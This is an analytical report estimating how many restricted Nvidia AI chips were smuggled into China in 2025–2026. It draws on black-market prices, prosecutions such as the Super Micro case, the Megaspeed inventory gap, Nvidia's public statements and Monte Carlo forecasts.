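The H20 restriction may have had more effect on demand for stronger chips. Several distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, but the restriction can't have started the trade in Blackwell chips, because The Wall Street Journal had reported Chinese orders for them in March, before the restriction. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, according to Epoch AI. It is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases. DigiTimes described demand for the B200, H100 and H200 as still robust that July. That makes sense for buyers who wanted to train models, since the H20 is a poor substitute for training.

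Prices rose much more steeply in 2026. The table shows what dealers in China were asking for a server with eight Blackwell chips.

| Date | Server | Price in China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million yuan |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan |
| June 2026 | B300 | More than 8 million yuan |
| November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million (about 24 million yuan) |

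The late 2025 and June prices come from the Financial Times, as cited by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The April price comes from Pan and colleagues, whose sources attributed it to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* adds that the price of A100 servers had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, and that renting chips in China cost at least as much as in the United States. Buyers would be unlikely to pay three times as much for a chip from 2020 if they could easily get newer ones. But Chinese customs was also blocking licensed H200s at the time, so the crackdown on smugglers was only one cause of the shortage.

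Ferreira (2026) reports the November price in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* and puts it at five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000, compared with nearly $400,000 in Tom's Hardware's June report. Either the servers differ or hardware has become more expensive everywhere, so not all of the increase reflects scarcity in China. The November price is also the top of the range, and an asking price may be far above what anyone pays.

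A fall in prices can also be misleading. According to TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted*, hoarders sold off their H100s before the H200 came out. Those chips were already in China, so the lower prices didn't mean that smugglers had brought in more. The high prices of 2026 don't mean that China's holdings have shrunk, either, because a crackdown slows new arrivals but doesn't remove installed chips.

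Prices also determine how many chips a dollar total represents. In July 2025, $1 billion bought roughly 18,000 B200s. In April 2026 it bought about 8,000 B300s, and at the highest asking price in November it would buy fewer than 2,400.

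## What prosecutions show

Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases involving more than $3 billion of servers. These cases provide some of the most exact figures available on smuggling, because prosecutors can demand invoices, shipping papers and private messages, and may have to defend their numbers in court. Reporters who interview smugglers often have only the smuggler's word, or a photo, for how many chips changed hands. Most of the prosecutors' figures are still allegations, however, and some include chips that never reached China.

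The table uses prosecutors' figures where they exist. The chip counts for Hao Global, ALX and Singapore come from Epoch AI's April 2026 list of known cases.

| Case | Shipments | Hardware | Value | Said to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro staff, New York | 2024–2025 | H100, H200 and B200 servers | About $2.5 billion bought | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
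| Hao Global, Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | October 2024 to January 2025 | A100s, H100s and H200s | Not stated | 400 A100s | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Up to 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1,600 chips | Two people charged, 2025 |
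| Server fraud, Singapore | By early 2025 | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million | Not established | Three people charged, February 2025 |
| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles | 2023–2024 | Restricted servers, model not named | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | Owner indicted, September 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Not stated | 130 B300 servers | Not stated | 74 servers | Nine people charged, August 2026 |
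| Orders through Thailand | Ordered from October 2023 | 750 servers in the first order | $170 million for the first order | None | Three people charged, March 2026 |

An indictment or complaint contains what prosecutors believe they can prove. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence that the crime happened, but a defendant who admits to a conspiracy doesn't necessarily accept every figure in the charges. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reviewed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments, but also a decision to exclude key evidence in one case, so some allegations may fail.

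The Singapore case is the hardest to use because the charge is fraud against the suppliers. Prosecutors don't need to trace any servers to China to prove that the accused lied about where they would end up. Two entries on Epoch AI's list correspond to the case, one of $140 million under the name Li Ming and one of $250 million under Aperia, a cloud company.

### What the $2.5 billion measures

On March 17, 2026, prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment against three people linked to Super Micro, and they unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

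The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. It says that Company-1 then had the servers repackaged and sent to China, and that the defendants hid this by using false documents and showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing machines.

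Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this total as the value of what the defendants smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers, not all, went to China, partly because Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many. They give a dollar value only for the shipments to China between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million.

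The $510 million is a minimum for about three weeks of a scheme that lasted much longer, and it covers only servers assembled in the United States. If the allegations are true, the total that reached China was almost certainly higher, though it could still be well below $2.5 billion.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the staff counted replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. With eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold about 16,900 chips. That is close to the number $510 million would buy, so the two figures may describe the same machines, and adding them could count those machines twice.

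Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to conspiring to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that his sentencing is due on September 8, 2027. The deal requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

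Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In July, *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (Börse Express, 2026) gave his trial date as November 2, 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court then moved the trial to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. The latest reported date is May 3, 2027 (EconoTimes, December 1). Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and Super Micro has cut ties with all three men.

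Sun's plea leaves little doubt that some diversion took place. Liaw's role and the total amount remain unproven. A trial could narrow the range considerably, because prosecutors might have to present shipment records they have so far only summarized.

### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. It assumes that half the chips were B200s and the rest H100s and H200s:

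40,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 2.5 = 140,000 H100e

The small difference from 141,000 comes from rounding. The conversion implies an average price of about $31,000 per chip. If the Hopper chips cost $25,600 each, Epoch AI's central price for 2025, the B200s must have cost about $37,000 each.

The mix of chips affects total computing power more than it affects the number of chips. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy 98,000 Hopper chips (98,000 H100e) or 68,000 B200s (169,000 H100e). Buying only B200s instead of only Hopper chips would cut the number of chips by 30% but raise the computing power by more than 70%.

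The even split is a reasonable guess. The indictment names all three models, and according to Epoch AI the diversion of B200s started in April 2025. For half the chips to be B200s, Company-1 would have had to spend about $1.5 billion on them in the last part of the scheme. At the pace of the $510 million batch, that would have taken about nine weeks.

The assumed price looks less reliable because Company-1 bought complete servers, not bare chips. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes an invoice from another case, in which Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

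Lui's shipments date from 2023 and 2024, so the chips were not Blackwells. His price per chip is about 38% above Epoch AI's figure of $25,600 for a Hopper. The estimate cited earlier for a complete H100 server has the same markup. If all of Company-1's servers cost 38% more than the bare chips, the $2.5 billion bought about 58,000 chips, or 102,000 H100e.

Some evidence points to a lower price. A 38% markup would put an eight-chip B200 server at just over $400,000, while dealers in China were asking only $420,000 to $490,000 in July 2025. That would leave little profit for smugglers, whose customers, Epoch AI estimates, might pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's implied price of about $295,000 per server leaves a more normal margin. The invoice also covers only one transaction and may include a reseller's profit. A fair estimate seems to be that Company-1 bought 58,000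 to 80,000 chips.

The larger uncertainty is how much of it reached China. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in its model. The next table adds the $510 million minimum and keeps the even split between Hopper chips and B200s.

| Value that reached China | Chips at Epoch AI's price | H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's price | H100-equivalents at a 38% higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
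| $510 million | 16,000 | 29,000 | 21,000 |
| $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 71,000 | 51,000 |
| $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 | 102,000 |

The highest result is nearly seven times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from uncertainty about the share that reached China, which a court may settle based on the evidence. Uncertainty about the price contributes much less.

### Shipments that failed

Dollar totals in criminal cases often include chips that officials intercepted or suppliers refused to send, because attempted smuggling is also a crime. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value at $160 million or more, but this covers everything that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export."

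Dividing the headline value of $160 million by a price of $31,000 per chip would give about 5,200 chips, nearly three times too many. Epoch AI instead uses 1,776, the number it believes reached China based on the plea deal. These would have cost about $55 million, which is consistent with the more than $50 million that Hsu and his company received by wire from China. The same investigation led to charges against two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

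The Janford Realtor case is much smaller. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used a sham property company in Tampa to buy chips for China. One defendant ran a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, which gave the group a source of supply (Fortune, 2025). *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the group got 400 A100s to China, but that law enforcement stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, the failed shipments contained about 130 H100e, slightly more than the 126 H100e from the A100s that reached China.

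Taiwanese prosecutors have given the clearest breakdown of how many servers reached China and how many did not. In the Keelung case they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees, over 130 B300 servers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that 50 servers went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the 74 that arrived held 592 B300s, or about 1,500 H100e. Counting all 130 servers would give about 2,600 H100e.

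Some smuggling schemes fail entirely. In October 2023, a man acting for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of them contained restricted chips, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors allege that he and two partners meant to send them to China. Gerut reports that a company's compliance checks blocked the order and that a later order for 500 servers also failed. Counting the 600 servers in the first order would wrongly add 4,800 chips to an estimate, at eight chips per server. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed.

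### What dates and invoices can settle

Court papers are most useful for checking other evidence. They include dates and chip models that dealers have no reason to remember accurately, and prices from actual orders rather than advertisements.

The Super Micro indictment is consistent with the Financial Times estimate that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of chips in the three months after the H20 restriction. Prosecutors allege that one group sent $510 million of servers in about three weeks of that period. The timing of B200 sales also fits, since the group allegedly began diverting B200s in April and several Chinese distributors started selling that model in May.

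The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the Financial Times total is what buyers in China paid and the $510 million is what Company-1 paid. With Epoch AI's markup of 1.5 to 2 times, the batch would have sold for $765 million to $1 billion. Either these servers make up most of the newspaper's total, or smugglers brought in much more than $1 billion that spring. If the allegation holds up, the newspaper's figure was a sensible minimum, and perhaps a cautious one.

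Court papers can also identify buyers, though often vaguely. In the EarthMade case, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The evidence is less specific for the $7.6 million order, where an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China.

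Other useful details, such as the exact number of chips, are missing because prosecutors don't need them to prove that a defendant broke the law. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, which announced the charges against two people connected with ALX Solutions, gives the value of the chips only as "tens of millions of dollars."

### The delay between shipment and charge

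A criminal case usually becomes public long after the chips have moved. The table measures the delay from the last shipment or order with a known date, which gives the shortest plausible figure.

| Case | Last dated shipment or order | Charges public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |
| Janford Realtor | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Super Micro staff | May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 months |
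| EarthMade Computer | 2024 | October 2026 | At least 21 months |
| Orders through Thailand | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |

In every case, charges came more than a year after the scheme began. AsiaOne reports that the Super Micro conspiracy began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the indictment. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specializes in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop and that current ones probably won't lead to charges for several more years.

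The delay can make a count of cases badly out of date. At the end of 2025, the court cases on Epoch AI's list other than Super Micro covered about 19,000 H100e, including all the servers in the Singapore case. When prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, the total rose to about 160,000 H100e, even though the servers had allegedly moved in 2024 and 2025.

Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample of smuggling. Every American case in the table involves a person or company in the United States, where investigators can seize records and make arrests. A group that buys servers in Malaysia through local front companies and sells them in Shenzhen is harder to find and charge. Taiwan and Singapore have begun to fill that gap, but each has only one case in the table so far.

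### Cases that surfaced after April 2026

Epoch AI's list, published on April 29, 2026, included alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025, half of them from the Super Micro case. Another 111,000 came from reporting on missing chips at the cloud provider Megaspeed. Later cases about shipments from the same years help show how complete the list was.

The EarthMade case is the best test so far. In September 2026, prosecutors charged Lui with sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar adds that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, so much of the business probably falls in the years Epoch AI covered.

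Prosecutors haven't named the chip model. The $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips at the invoice price of $35,000 each, or 12,000 at the $25,000 that Epoch AI used for the Singapore case. If the chips were H100s, the case would increase the April list's total by 3% to 4%, and the 19,000 H100e in the court cases other than Super Micro by 45% to 63%.

Some of these servers may already be on the list as part of another entry. Epoch AI included several deals that anonymous brokers had described to reporters in 2024, and Lui's Malaysian customers could have supplied one of them, but nobody has published enough detail to check.

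The Keelung case adds only about 1,500 H100e. It also may not belong to the same period, because the B300 was new in 2025 and some of the servers may have reached China in 2026.

These cases prove that the April list was incomplete, but they are little help in estimating how much is still missing. A 3% to 4% increase in seven months could mean that investigators had already found most of the large schemes, but it could equally mean that they find very few, or that cases from 2025 have yet to be indicted. The list missed EarthMade's shipments even though the last of them were at least 16 months old when Epoch AI published. Shipments from late 2025 had been in China for only a few months by then.

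The detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled chips that has come to light, can't be calculated from the cases, so models of total smuggling have to use an assumed one. The number of new cases is also a poor guide to the scale of smuggling because their sizes vary so much. Raising the April total by half would take one more case the size of Super Micro or more than ten the size of EarthMade.

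## Inventories, inspections and Nvidia's own statements

The second-largest entry on Epoch AI's April list, 111,000 H100e at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, comes from reporters' comparison of import and inventory figures rather than from a prosecution. Megaspeed had imported far more chips than Nvidia had found in the company's data centers. This method needs no informant or seized shipment, so it can reveal missing chips long before anyone files charges, but it can't show where they went.

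### Subtracting the chips found from the chips imported

Megaspeed buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing time on it. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online reports that Alibaba is one of Megaspeed's main customers. Chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia or Indonesia don't count toward China's holdings, because Alibaba accesses them remotely.

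Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding through November 2025. It also reported that Nvidia had cataloged Megaspeed-owned machines equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI quotes both GPU counts.

136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for

Bloomberg's $4.6 billion import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Two months earlier, The New York Times had used another trade database, ImportGenius, to trace nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The two figures don't conflict, because Bloomberg's covers two countries. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion, but it credits the two news organizations,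 so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

The gap is less certain than either of the counts used to calculate it. If each count were off by up to 10%, the true gap could be anywhere from 28,000 to 72,000 chips.

Converting the gap to H100e requires another assumption. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s:

40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 × 1 = 110,000 H100e

If all the missing chips were Hoppers, the total would be only 50,000 H100e. Blackwells made up more than half of Megaspeed's imports, so Epoch AI's assumption implies that they were more likely to go missing than Hoppers. Smugglers may have taken the chips that Chinese buyers wanted most, but Blackwells were also the newest machines, so they were the most likely to be waiting for installation.

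### Where else the chips could be

Nvidia's staff may have finished their count before the last imports arrived. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, but the customs records run through November. Megaspeed could still have received servers from other companies, since most of the hardware The New York Times traced came from the American branch of a sanctioned Chinese company. Epoch AI identifies Megaspeed's suppliers as Aivres and Nvidia.

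Some servers may have been in storage because companies bought chips faster than they could find power for them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, and Blackwells need more.

Others may have been at sites that Nvidia's staff didn't visit. Megaspeed also has a company in Thailand, which the Malaysian and Indonesian records don't cover. Nvidia cataloged only machines that Megaspeed owned, so any that Megaspeed had sold to another operator would be missing from the catalog, even if they were still running in Malaysia.

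The import count could also be too high. A server that landed in Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records, unless someone removed the duplicates. The import list and the catalog are also comparable only if they use the same unit, and Nvidia sometimes counts a Blackwell chip as two GPUs. If Megaspeed had imported 50,000 Blackwells and 36,000 Hoppers, an import list that counted each Blackwell twice would show 136,000 GPUs, while a catalog that counted each once would show 86,000, even with no chips missing. The published totals alone don't rule out this hypothetical case.

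These explanations could plausibly account for part of the gap, but they are less likely to account for all of it. 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, and a rental company earns nothing from servers that are still in boxes. Storage is also a weaker explanation now than in December 2025, since machines that were waiting for power then should mostly be running by now.

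Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes a rougher check that doesn't rely on Nvidia's catalog. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. All 136,000 chips would need about 190 megawatts. The shortfall suggests that some chips were not running at those sites, but Megaspeed may have had undisclosed space elsewhere.

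If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Southeast Asia, Epoch AI's total for alleged diversions would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed is a different company from the unnamed Company-1 in the Super Micro case, so as far as anyone knows, the missing chips don't overlap with that case.

### What Megaspeed and the authorities say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

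A census could settle much of the argument if the law firm opened the boxes and published serial numbers, locations and dates. A total alone would be less useful, because the client chose the firm and outsiders couldn't compare the machines with import papers.

The US government says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials inspected Megaspeed in person in Singapore in June 2025, with local law enforcement. They couldn't have counted the whole fleet on that visit, because the chips in Bloomberg's total had gone to Malaysia and Indonesia. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)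 reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that his country would continue its own investigation.

A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters now need a license to send them any item covered by the US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department didn't say in the rule that diversion had occurred. The listing therefore doesn't justify reclassifying the 50,000 chips from "missing" to "smuggled."

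### Servers found in China

According to a New York Times investigation, reporters found nearly 400 restricted servers in China in November and December 2026, at companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). The servers were in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells.

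The companies had pledged the servers as collateral for loans, so the machines appeared in filings with China's central bank. The filings give serial numbers but don't mention Nvidia. Reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, to learn which processors were inside. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

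This is much better evidence than a dealer's advertisement, because a lender has a reason to check that its collateral exists. But at eight chips per server, 400 servers hold only about 3,200 chips, or 6% of Megaspeed's gap. The mix of chips doesn't fit well either, since the 28 Blackwell servers would hold 224 chips, while Epoch AI's assumption puts about 40,000 Blackwells among the missing chips.

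Bloomberg had already found some Blackwells at a linked site in Shanghai. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) adds that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte. Shuoyao, the company that pledged it, described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation." The rack's 72 chips equal about 180 H100e. Some of the Blackwell servers in the New York Times investigation may be part of the same equipment.

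The loan filings connect the servers to Alice Huang's business network, but not to Megaspeed's imports. To make that connection, investigators would need to find the servers' serial numbers in Megaspeed's shipping papers or Nvidia's catalog. Even a few dozen matches would show that Megaspeed was a source of smuggled chips, but not how many of the other missing chips were smuggled the same way.

The method could also work for companies with no link to Megaspeed. It would give only a minimum count, because it misses servers that their owners bought without a loan or didn't pledge as collateral.

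### What an inspection can verify

An inspector can establish that a working server was in a building on a given day by reading its serial number. A full inspection can do this for every server at a site. Comparing the resulting list with sales records shows which servers are missing, provided the inspector has records from everyone who sold to the site. Nvidia may not have sales records for servers that other companies built and sold.

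Smugglers may move servers after an inspection. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese appliance company's order for 300 servers was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia to check that the equipment was installed properly. An inspector who came before the servers left Malaysia for China could have found nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware notes that in other cases smugglers removed the chips from the servers after an inspection.

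An inspection can also be wrong at the time it is made, because a count of cases or labels can include machines that don't work or aren't real, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Sometimes the owner refuses access. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when it wouldn't let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list.

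Megaspeed's claim that it cooperated with inspections doesn't necessarily contradict Huang's account, because the company was talking about US government inspections and Huang about a visit by Nvidia. But if Nvidia's staff left boxed servers out of the catalog, some of the 50,000 missing chips were in the building when they visited. Huang didn't say how many boxes there were, and nobody outside Megaspeed can tell whether they stayed there.

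The gap is too large where it counts chips in boxes that Nvidia couldn't open as missing, and too small where chips left after Nvidia had cataloged them, because those still count as found. The 50,000 could therefore be larger or smaller than the number of chips Megaspeed may have lost to China.

Repeated checks would be harder to defeat than a single visit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their rented-out chips are. If a chip stopped reporting, investigators could start from its last reported location and date. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken or switched off. Researchers would benefit only if Nvidia or the government published the results.

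### From "no evidence" to the Senate

Nvidia long said publicly that it knew of no diversion. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS paper on smuggling, writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had insisted for years that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report of May 17, 2025 in which Huang said this.

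Megaspeed resisted inspections, so Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Yet in July, when the Financial Times reported $1 billion of smuggled chips, Nvidia again said it had no evidence of any diversion.

Nvidia could defend that answer, since a refused inspection doesn't prove that chips have gone to China. But the public didn't know that the company had just cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia over the matter. Anyone who took the July statement to mean that Nvidia had looked and found nothing suspicious would have been misled.

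In June 2026, Huang told shareholders that data centers built with smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). Nvidia had made a similar argument the year before.

Huang finally acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked him whether he believed that Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang replied (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

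In the rest of his answer, Huang blamed "sources of leakages" along the supply chain between Nvidia and the data centers (transcript by Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). He didn't say how many chips were involved, which companies were responsible, or when the smuggling had taken place.

His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), contains no quantities of smuggled or missing chips either. Huang wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," that recent press reports had raised more questions, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That last claim could be true however many chips were smuggled, because it covers only what Nvidia believed about its own customers, and a smuggler can buy from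 a server maker or a dealer instead.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Her figure covers sales rather than smuggling. It is about half of ChinaTalk's count of legal sales, but close to the usual estimate of H20 shipments in 2024 alone. Warren also quoted Huang as once saying that he "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia has a complete count, it would be the most useful unpublished document on this case. Huang may not be able to explain it, since he told House lawmakers on December 1 that he couldn't recall key details about Megaspeed, according to Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026).

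### How far to trust Nvidia

Nvidia is a very good source on its own sales, such as the H20 revenue it reported for the April 2025 quarter. Securities law requires it to report revenue accurately, and auditors check its accounts.

No such rule requires Nvidia to count the chips that other companies resell, and it has had good reasons not to look closely. Evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter export controls, which Nvidia has long opposed, and may lead to investigations of its customers. Its denials in 2025 therefore deserve almost no weight in an estimate.

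The December admission is more believable because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it came after prosecutors and reporters had already established the same thing. It gives researchers no reason to raise or lower their totals.

Nvidia's catalog of 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed is more useful than any of these statements. Nvidia would have preferred to find every chip, so if its staff were biased, they probably counted too many. That makes the gap somewhat more credible, but it is still uncertain because there were boxes they couldn't open.

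## Models that estimate total smuggling

Court cases, press reports and missing inventory cover only the smuggling that someone has noticed, so researchers have to guess the rest to estimate the total. Every major published total comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats one calculation many times with inputs drawn at random. Epoch AI used the same method for H20 sales.

ChinaTalk estimated smuggling by running a simulation 200,000 times, drawing new values for the unknown quantities each time. Suppose the number of chips smuggled in a year is the number of dealers multiplied by the number each one sells. Nobody knows either figure, so the researcher gives each a range and decides which values in it are more likely. The computer might draw 60 dealers who sell 500 chips each in one run, for a total of 30,000, and 110 dealers who sell 4,000 each in the next, for a total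 of 440,000.

A simulation is a good way to combine several uncertain inputs, but it adds no information about smuggling. If the researcher's range for sales per dealer is too high, running the calculation 200,000 times won't correct it.

### The forecasts of 2023

Grunewald and Aird, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China* on October 4, 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 to Chinese buyers. They guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year. They also asked how many could arrive in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state set out to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new steps to stop them.

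They modeled two routes. In one, smugglers use many shell companies, each of which buys about 100 chips a year from Nvidia's distributors. In the other, they set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, order servers in bulk, and keep some of them running as cover. For the cloud route, the central guesses were two companies buying 8,000 chips a year each, with 80% of the chips sent on to China and 2% of those lost on the way:

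2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 12,544 chips

The simulation estimated 14,000 chips, with a 95% interval of 900 to 210,000. Its estimate for the shell-company route was only 1,500, although multiplying the central guesses for that route gives about 6,300. Many runs must have drawn very low values, since the interval for that route starts at 10 chips.

Grunewald and Aird made an overall forecast of 5,500 chips for 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. Their forecast was lower than the result for the cloud route partly because they thought large-scale smuggling was harder in practice than it looks.

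Later that month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gave a somewhat higher forecast based on the same research. It projected that thousands to tens of thousands of chips would be smuggled each year if smugglers made a concerted effort, though the simulated results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. For 2024, it gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled.

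### Multiplying dealers by sales

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist could use journalists' counts of the dealers in China. They assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. When a range is this wide, researchers usually take its middle in terms of ratios, by multiplying the two ends and taking the square root. That gives 75.5 dealers and about 1,565 chips each:

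75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

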